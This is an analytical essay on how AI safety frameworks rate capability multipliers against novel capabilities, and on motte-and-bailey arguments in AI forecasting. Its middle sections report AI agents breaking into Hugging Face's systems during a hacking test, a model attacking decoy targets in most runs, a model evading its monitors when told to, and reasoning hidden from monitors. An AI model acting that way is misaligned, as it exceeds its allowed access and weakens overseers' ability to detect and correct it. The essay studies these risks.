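The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counted both novelty and speed. One of its thresholds was substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately well-resourced state, which a model could reach by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or removing technical barriers. The February 2026 version separated known biological and chemical weapons from novel ones, which is closer to OpenAI's approach. For AI research, Anthropic watches for a doubling of the pace of progress, the figure at issue in its August 2026 risk report.

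The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly did not distinguish efficiency gains from new capabilities. Its thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks depended on whether a model would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, whether or not their methods were new. It did set separate thresholds for AI research, one for a model that sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate and another for a model that could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

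DeepMind's criterion is more principled than OpenAI's, since an attack does no less harm to its victim when the method is old. But applying it requires estimating how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed, and there is little evidence about either. Testers can check more directly whether a model finds an unknown flaw in a browser. OpenAI's criterion is best understood as a practical substitute for an estimate of harm, and it works only as long as new methods are more harmful than old ones.

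### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

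OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release, reports that the company's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

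Irregular, an outside security firm, reported more limited results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of Astra's attacks exploited unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests may have defined "hardened" differently. The evidence is good that Astra can break some well-defended software without help, but weaker that it can do so for "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires.

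None of these tests included people working on the same targets with the same budget, so they cannot show how much labour Astra saves. Specialist teams do find such flaws, and brokers have offered more than a million dollars for a working attack on a phone. Astra is probably a multiplier for a government that can pay such prices, as the attack on HAWK would have been for a well-funded reviewer, but it would be a new capability for a small criminal group.

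Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Someone with a fixed budget could pay for about three times as many successes on the problems that both models can solve. New capabilities and efficiency multipliers often arrive in the same model, and a single rating does not show how much each adds to the danger.

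### Attempts, success and severity

The expected harm from an attack in a given year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the harm that a success does. With invented numbers:

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
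| A new kind of attack | 5 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 |

Here the new kind of attack causes five times as much expected harm as ordinary attempts do after the multiplier, although hardly anyone tries it. This is the best argument for worrying mainly about new capabilities, since the severity of attacks can differ by a factor of thousands and few multipliers are that large. But if AI made ordinary attempts a hundred times as common, their expected harm would be 100, twice that of the new attack.

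The calculation also assumes that the success rate of ordinary attempts doesn't depend on how many there are. Real defences have limited capacity because somebody has to look into each alarm, so enough attempts can overwhelm them even if attackers gain no new capabilities. Suppose the defenders can handle 200 attempts a year, and any beyond that succeed 20% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts in a year, the first 200 then cause an expected harm of 2 and the other 800 cause 160. The total is 162, more than three times the harm of the new attack, and 440 attempts would be enough to match the new attack's harm.

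Defenders can use AI too. If it also lets them handle ten times as many attempts, the expected harm of 1,000 attempts goes back to 10. Forecasting harm from a multiplier therefore requires comparing the growth of attacks with the growth of defences. OpenAI similarly justifies its High threshold in cybersecurity by saying that automation might upset the current balance between attack and defence.

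Multipliers also increase the number of people who can attempt an attack. Suppose 30,000 people have a dangerous skill, and one person in a million would use it for mass murder. The expected number of would-be killers with the skill is 0.03. If AI gives the skill to 30 million people, the expected number is 30. Each novice gains a new capability, but the world gets a thousand times as many possible attackers using an existing method. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers this case, which could easily be as dangerous as the one covered by the Critical threshold, where AI helps a much smaller number of experts do something worse.

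The attempts may also come from the AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then simulated that test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

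This is progress per task, but the number of incidents also depends on the number of tasks. If Astra does three times as much work at half the incident rate, it still causes one and a half times as many incidents, and each could be worse because Astra is a better hacker. Even a model that behaves well in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a company that runs a million tasks a day. OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

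Expected harm doesn't show how different the cases would look from year to year. With 1,000 ordinary attempts, about ten succeed every year, so defenders can study them and improve. With five attempts at the new attack, none succeeds in about 95% of years, and in the others the harm is 1,000. Several years without a success would be likely even if the danger is real, so they are weak evidence that it is not.

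### What attackers have done with AI

AI companies look for attackers among their users and publish some of what they find. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini, the company's AI model, mostly to research targets, fix code, translate and write. Google concluded that AI made them more productive but had not given them novel capabilities. OpenAI, which had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster.

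In November 2025 Google reported that some malicious programs were sending requests to a language model while they ran, for example to get new commands or to rewrite parts of their own code. Most of these programs looked like experiments, but hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used one in Ukraine. Malware that changes itself to avoid detection has existed for decades, and the program used in Ukraine stole files, as much other malware does. Google had found a new method of attack, but not necessarily a new kind of harm. Similarly, a familiar method can cause a new kind of harm if AI makes it common enough.

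Anthropic reported a different sort of case that month, in which hackers who were probably working for the Chinese state used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. Most of the tools were standard ones that anyone can download, and the hackers got into only a few of the targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

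In the harm calculation, AI raised the number of attempts a small team could make, while the chance of success stayed low and the severity was that of ordinary espionage. The case is still a reason not to dismiss multipliers, because if one team can attack 30 organisations at once with little human labour, defenders may reach their limit sooner than they planned. In February 2026 Google reported that attackers were using AI at more stages of their work, but that it had not seen state-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability.

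These reports are good evidence about what ordinary attackers did with the chatbots and agents of 2025. They cannot show much about models at the Critical level, because Astra came out later. They are also weak evidence about how much harm AI has done overall, because a company can see only some of it.

An AI company can read what its users type and link accounts that behave alike, but it cannot see people who use other companies' models or run open models on their own computers. When a user asks for help with code, the company usually cannot tell whether the code worked or whom it hurt, and victims rarely know whether AI was involved. Careful attackers may split a job into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, a pattern that OpenAI's safeguards for Astra try to catch. The attackers a company catches may therefore be the less skilled ones, who are the least likely to do anything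 new.

The company also cannot tell what its users would have managed without AI. A hacker who asks a chatbot to fix a script might have fixed it alone in an hour, or might never have fixed it. A report's conclusion that AI has brought productivity gains and no new capabilities partly reflects the judgment of analysts who compare the requests with methods they already know.

### Uplift studies and their comparison groups

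To test what people would have managed without AI, researchers can run an uplift study. They give one group AI and another group only non-AI tools, then compare the results. The findings depend heavily on which tools the comparison group has.

OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by comparison with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Suppose a company instead compared each model with its predecessor, and each model made novices 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did. No single release would look alarming, but after ten releases novices would be 6.2 times as likely to succeed as at the start. A fixed baseline captures this cumulative increase. But it also counts help that an attacker could get from a competitor's model, so it overstates what a company could prevent by withholding its own model. A government deciding how much to spend on detecting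 epidemics needs the total increase since 2021, while a company deciding on one release also needs to know what help is already available.

Early studies found little uplift. In one that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and some in each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. By May 2025, in an Anthropic study where participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold.

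A good plan does not make someone competent in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills as work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. This is reassuring about the models of that time, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from a small loss to a 2.6-fold gain.

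Small gains can matter when a project has many steps. A novice with a 50% chance of completing each of five steps has about a 3% chance of completing them all. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 33%. But if AI helps with only four steps and the fifth still fails 99% of the time, the overall chance stays below 1%. Researchers therefore can't learn much about the whole project from a study of one step, such as planning, unless they know which steps are the bottlenecks. OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks.

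OpenAI bases its rating of Astra in biology largely on tests of the model alone. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while the 36 virologists who set the human benchmark averaged 22%. On a test of faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% that marks a strong expert. Astra exceeded the cutoff on three of the four tests for the High threshold, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it notes that laboratory uplift studies could change that conclusion.

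For the Critical threshold, OpenAI has Astra predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests. OpenAI set three of the marks partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and calls all four preliminary. OpenAI gives no human scores on these tests, so they do not show how much Astra would add to an expert's work. Measuring that would require comparing experts with AI to equally good experts without it, on a problem that experts have so far failed to solve. Most people in both groups would probably fail, which would make uplift hard to detect for the same reason as in the laboratory trial.

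OpenAI's own experts took the opposite approach in their cybersecurity assessment, testing whether Astra could succeed with as little human help as possible. That is the right test for the danger of AI working alone. It would miss a model that fails alone but makes a skilled attacker much better, and OpenAI says that most research on security flaws combines a person with an agent.

### Less time to find and fix problems

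A multiplier applied to AI research can be dangerous even without an attacker. OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement partly by the risk that a large speedup in research could produce new abilities and new risks, including risks to human control of the AI, faster than its staff can identify and deal with them. This could happen well before AI research meets the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

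Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every 20 weeks and takes eight weeks to find and fix a serious fault in each. It finishes 12 weeks before the next generation is ready. If research becomes five times as fast but repairs do not, a new generation is ready every four weeks, and by the time the company has fixed the original fault, it has built two more generations that may share it. If AI speeds up repairs fivefold too, they take 1.6 weeks, and the company again finishes before the next generation is ready.

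Some safety work is hard to speed up. An eight-week laboratory trial may end after the model it tests is already out of date. Outside testers need access to the model and time to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Astra was released only 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability.

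OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models after the Hugging Face incident. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Researchers also had to move their work into more isolated systems before resuming it. This is evidence that a company can gain time when its safeguards fall behind. But OpenAI made the largest of these changes after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so the delay was partly a response to a failure.

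One of the new safeguards shows how speed weakens human oversight. Automated monitors now check what the models do, using roughly 20% as much computing as it takes to run those models. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a flagged concern. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. In that hour, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person can do ten hours' worth of work, and a thousand such agents can do more than a thousand working days' worth. An automatic stop, which OpenAI also uses for Astra, avoids the wait but interrupts more legitimate work.

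Monitoring also became harder from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Most monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, so its estimate could be too high. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, though the monitors still caught it every time in a test that required long reasoning.

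OpenAI defines High capability in self-improvement as a productivity gain, so the most direct evidence for it would be how much more its researchers get done with the model. Astra's rating rests instead on tests of the model's ability. In one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 problems, most of them bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Both that score and the overall rating were below the threshold for High. An ability test could mislead in either direction, because a model that solves 78% of such problems might save researchers a lot of time, or very little if someone has to check every answer.

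The next rating came on 17 November, 75 days after the release of the original Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the new Astra as High in self-improvement and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The framework requires stronger security for a High model and treats the rating as a sign that large safety investments should already be well under way.

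Faster AI research can also help the people who look for problems. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and Astra wrote both attacks and repairs for the flaws it found. But browser users are safe from a flaw only once they have installed the repair, and hospitals and power companies often take months to update their systems. A multiplier therefore helps attackers more than defenders when a single fast organisation can attack but defence depends on many slow ones.

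Competition limits how much time any one company can gain. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even if every company followed such a rule in good faith, safeguards could weaken with each release, because the rule ties each company's safeguards to those of the least careful one.

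## Arguments that retreat from a bold claim to a safe one

It is much easier to show that AI speeds up existing work than to show that it will transform the world, so some people who argue for transformation end up defending only the speed-up. They might say that AI will soon remake the economy but, when critics object, defend only the claim that it helps programmers write code faster. Sceptics might make a similar retreat, from saying that AI is just another tool to saying only that growth figures have not moved.

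In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after a kind of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. People lived in the bailey, withdrew to the motte during a serious attack, and returned once the attackers had left. In a motte-and-bailey argument, the bailey is the bold claim that someone wants others to accept, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend.

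A single ambiguous sentence can express both a bold claim and a safe one. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a radical doctrine, but it can also mean only that society shapes people's beliefs about right and wrong. "AI now does AI research" could mean that AI runs experiments for people or that it can do the research without people.

Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to popularise the term "motte-and-bailey", which many people now use for a fallacy. In a later blog post, Shackel objected that a motte-and-bailey is a set of claims, which can be held by several people collectively. The fallacy is to offer arguments for the modest claim (the motte) as if they supported the bold one (the bailey). His version covers movements in which some members make the bold claim while others defend the modest one. But it makes unfair accusations easy, since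 any large group includes somebody who exaggerates.

People also narrow their claims for good reasons. Someone who clarifies a claim explains what they meant all along, and their earlier words should fit the explanation. Someone who changes their mind gives up the bold claim and any conclusions they drew from it. In a motte-and-bailey, the speaker returns to the bold claim after the critic has left, so the best evidence for telling these cases apart is what the speaker says later.

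Shackel thought that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey was "invariably fatal" to it. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) argues that obscurities in his account complicate its stronger claims, including this one. The claim is clearly too strong for forecasts, because a bold forecast can come true even if people have argued for it badly.

### A clarification in January 2025

Greenblatt and Ruthenis disagreed about what AI companies' hiring implied, but at first they were also arguing about two different claims. Greenblatt suggested that AI might increase the labour going into AI research tenfold. Ruthenis answered that experiments depend on computing power, so running ten times as many small ones would not make research ten times as fast. Greenblatt replied that he meant only the labour, as if OpenAI's researchers worked ten times as fast. Whether research would then speed up as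 much was a separate question. Ruthenis agreed that this was a "meaningfully different" claim and said he should have noticed.

Someone can expect a tenfold gain in research labour and only a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt attributed very roughly two-fifths of past progress in language models to higher spending on training, one-fifth to better hardware and two-fifths to better algorithms. If algorithmic progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, the figure Tadepalli used for Anthropic, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. If the contributions from spending and hardware continue at the old pace, overall progress is 0.6 + 0.4 × 3.5, or about twice as fast.

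This was a clarification because Greenblatt's earlier remark had already referred to the labour input. The claim he kept was also far from safe, since Ruthenis disputed it and expected even the labour input to double at most. Greenblatt did withdraw his comparison of the AI systems to junior employees, and said they would have to be about as good as the median engineer an AI company hires. That made his forecast harder to fulfil, so it was not a retreat to a safer claim.

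Greenblatt's argument would have been a motte-and-bailey if he had first forecast research at ten times the speed, answered the objection about computing power by saying he meant only labour, and a week later used the tenfold research speed to predict AGI within two years. His reply to Ruthenis could have been word for word the same in that case, so a single comment is rarely enough to tell a retreat from a clarification.

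### Ninety percent of the code

A forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a harder case. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

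In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, and 90% on only a minority of teams. He was less concerned that Amodei's forecast was too aggressive than that Amodei had not admitted the error. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical post from late 2025, called Amodei's answer "a bailey within a bailey".

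In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but that the share of lines written by AI was "a very weak criterion". He said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a scale that runs from AI writing 90% of the lines, through AI doing all of today's software tasks, to a 90% fall in demand for engineers, which he also expects eventually. Patel observed that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in some sense.

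Amodei's answer about jobs is a clarification, because he had said in March 2025 that programmers would still decide what an app should do and how to design it. His answer about whose code he meant looks more like a retreat. The Information took the forecast to cover all code everywhere and judged it a failure. Amodei narrowed it to Anthropic and some other companies, then to many teams, and four months later again said it had come true at Anthropic.

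Claude's share of the code may have risen enough in those months to make the later statement true. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the AI-written share across the company at "pretty much 100%". But Anthropic's own figure for merged code in May was only "more than 80%". People may have been counting different things, since Greenblatt thought that counting scripts that run only once would bring even the 2025 share closer to 90%.

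Others judged Amodei more kindly. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded after a year that his main error was being too facile. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* treats the forecast as a sign of honesty, because naming a date far earlier than everyone else's does little for a forecaster's reputation.

Even a correct forecast about code would not show that AI will soon transform the economy. Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that he was deliberately claiming less than he believed when he discussed software. This is a fair way to argue, provided that listeners do not take his evidence about code as support for the larger forecast.

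### The sceptics' version

The phrase "normal technology" has drawn a similar complaint. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which hardly sounds normal. The charge fails against Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) because they stated at the start of *AI as Normal Technology* that "normal" covered even electricity and the internet, rather than retreating to that meaning later.

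*AI as Normal Technology* presents its title phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the core claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, and says many readers would find this nearly a tautology. A near-tautology cannot establish that AI will take decades to spread, so that prediction has to rest on the evidence about how slowly organisations change. A reader who knows only the title might conclude that AI is just a tool and then defend that view by pointing to growth figures, but the essay itself does not make that retreat.

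*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes the bold claim that generative AI can do little of practical or financial value for business customers. In the discussion below the post, a sceptic accepted that it was useful for coding and customer support. By the spring of 2026, some sceptics were arguing that AI could earn a great deal of money without leading to AGI. That is a reasonable position, but it is a different claim, and anyone who moves to it from the first one should say that revenue has proved them wrong about AI's financial value.

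In *The Conflation Problem*, Pellon (2026) accuses the writer Cory Doctorow of moving from a safe claim (the motte) to a bold one (the bailey). In her reading, he starts from the claim that companies have incentives to create hype and concludes that the technology does not work. The incentives are a good reason to distrust a chief executive's figures about his own company, but they have no bearing on trials that outsiders run. Pellon also points out that Britain's railway bubble burst in 1847, although the railways worked.

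### Rival meanings of recursive self-improvement

These shifts are easy to make with expressions that people already use for claims of very different strength. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill reported that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI's abilities feed back into improving AI, but that people disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Karpathy and Elon Musk have used it for any feedback at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for AI that can develop its own successor without people.

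Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using it as a technical term. Cunningham and colleagues define several narrower terms in their paper on the subject, and the table compares these with the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps to improve AI | It clearly does, but most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind |
| AI research is automatable: AI can match human researchers on its own at the same cost | Not yet; Anthropic wrote in June that no AI could build its successor unaided |
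| Progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and hardware fixed | Rough estimates put the feedback at a little over half the necessary strength |
| AI capabilities become infinite in finite time | Some models have this property, but nobody could observe it |

Automating research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve. Progress can also accelerate while people still do some of the research, as it does in Tadepalli's model. Evidence for one row of the table is therefore often weak evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's help with research as evidence of a sustained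 process that runs with little human direction.

A company can truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun when it means only that its models help its researchers, but readers who know Good's argument will expect an intelligence explosion. Clark avoided this ambiguity in his newsletter, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds. Lambert also separates the two claims in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found similar confusion in technical work, where terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions.

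### How to check an argument

A reader can check whether an argument has shifted from a bold claim to a safe one by writing down both, with a date, a scope and a measure for each. The bold claim "AI will remake the economy" might become "American income per person will grow by at least 6% a year from 2032 to 2034". The safe claim might be "AI tools made American programmers at least 20% faster in 2026". A sceptic's bold claim might be that growth will stay below 3% a year until 2040, and the safe one that national figures through 2026 show no clear effect of AI. Writing the claims down this way often ends the argument, because the two sides turn out to accept each other's safe claims.

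The safe claim may be true and still not support the conclusion. Faster programming does not imply 6% growth, since Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Flat figures through 2026 do not imply slow growth until 2040 either, because they also fit the early years of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

Forecasters sometimes distinguish the two claims clearly but still draw too strong a conclusion from the safe one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic separates a conservative reading of its evidence, in which Claude never learns to choose good research directions, from a bolder one in which it does. It says that even the conservative reading implies "compounding acceleration". But its evidence is that each researcher now directs much more work, which shows that research has become faster, not that it will keep getting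 faster. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, this kind of help produces a one-time jump.

A safe claim can also be enough to support a different conclusion. One reader of the post about the AI bubble argued that a 10% chance of AGI in the near future would justify the effort that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) put into AI safety. This may be a good defence of the spending, but it doesn't support a forecast that AGI is likely. Others replied that whether the spending is justified depends on what else the money could do and on whether some AI safety work does harm.

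Each claim can also be tested by asking what would refute it. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposes bets for this purpose. One is whether any G7 country will have three straight years of 6% growth in income per person before general-purpose robots are common. Such growth would be strong evidence against the view that physical work holds everything else back. Another is whether spending on AI hardware, including Nvidia's data-centre revenue, will double in the year to late 2026. Nvidia's total revenue did double in the quarter it reported in November, and data centres supplied about 93% of it (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). But rising investment is a poor test of either bold claim, because it could reflect a bubble as well as a transformation.

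In the debate about an AI bubble, a sceptic argued that a collapse in AI investment would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, while continued success would not be strong evidence for it. One result can be stronger evidence than the other, but if a crash would count against imminent AGI, the absence of a crash must count at least a little in its favour. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI soon at 10%, and thinks a crash is 10% likely if AGI is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. A crash should lower their estimate to about 2%, and its absence should raise it to 20%.

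Finally, forecasters can give each claim its own probability, as Ruthenis did in a September 2025 comment on Mowshowitz (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable", denied that it was progress towards AGI, and gave about a 20% chance that language models would still lead to something transformative or catastrophic. Readers can see what he would have to revise if he were wrong, and that conceding the rapid progress doesn't weaken his main claim.

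### Chains and routes

Many bold forecasts are chains of steps that each "could" happen. For example, AI could automate engineering, which could speed up research, which could lead to better AI. If a chain has five steps and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. Readers also can't tell from "could" how likely a step is, because people use the word for chances of 5% as well as 70%.

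Steps that are possible separately may not be possible together. An AI company could use its chips to run a million AI engineers or a huge number of experiments, but not both at once.

Multiplying the separate chances can also make a chain look too unlikely, because steps often succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI overcomes obstacles easily. If it does, each of the five steps has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each step is then 70% likely overall, but the whole chain has a 40% chance, not the 17% that multiplying would give. *Five Hinge‑Questions* warns that its questions are not independent, but then counts the answers. Three optimistic answers put the median forecast in 2026–29 and two pessimistic ones put it after 2040, so someone with three optimistic and two pessimistic answers would get both forecasts.

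Several routes to the same result support a forecast better than one long chain of steps does. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. Greenblatt's "could" partly reflected this, since he offered cheap, fast engineering as one of several plausible ways for AI to speed up research. Changing to another route after an objection is therefore not always a retreat, but the objection should still lower confidence in the forecast. If a critic disproves one of the three routes, the chance falls to 51%, and a believer whose confidence stays the same was probably not relying on that route.

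Routes can also share a weakness. If a shortage of computing power has a 50% chance of blocking all three, and each has a 60% chance of succeeding otherwise, each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47%. The same arithmetic applies to sceptics' lists of obstacles. Three independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of stopping a transformation, would stop it 66% of the time. If "regulation", "slow adoption" and "cautious managers" are mostly three names for the same obstacle, the chance is much closer to 30%.
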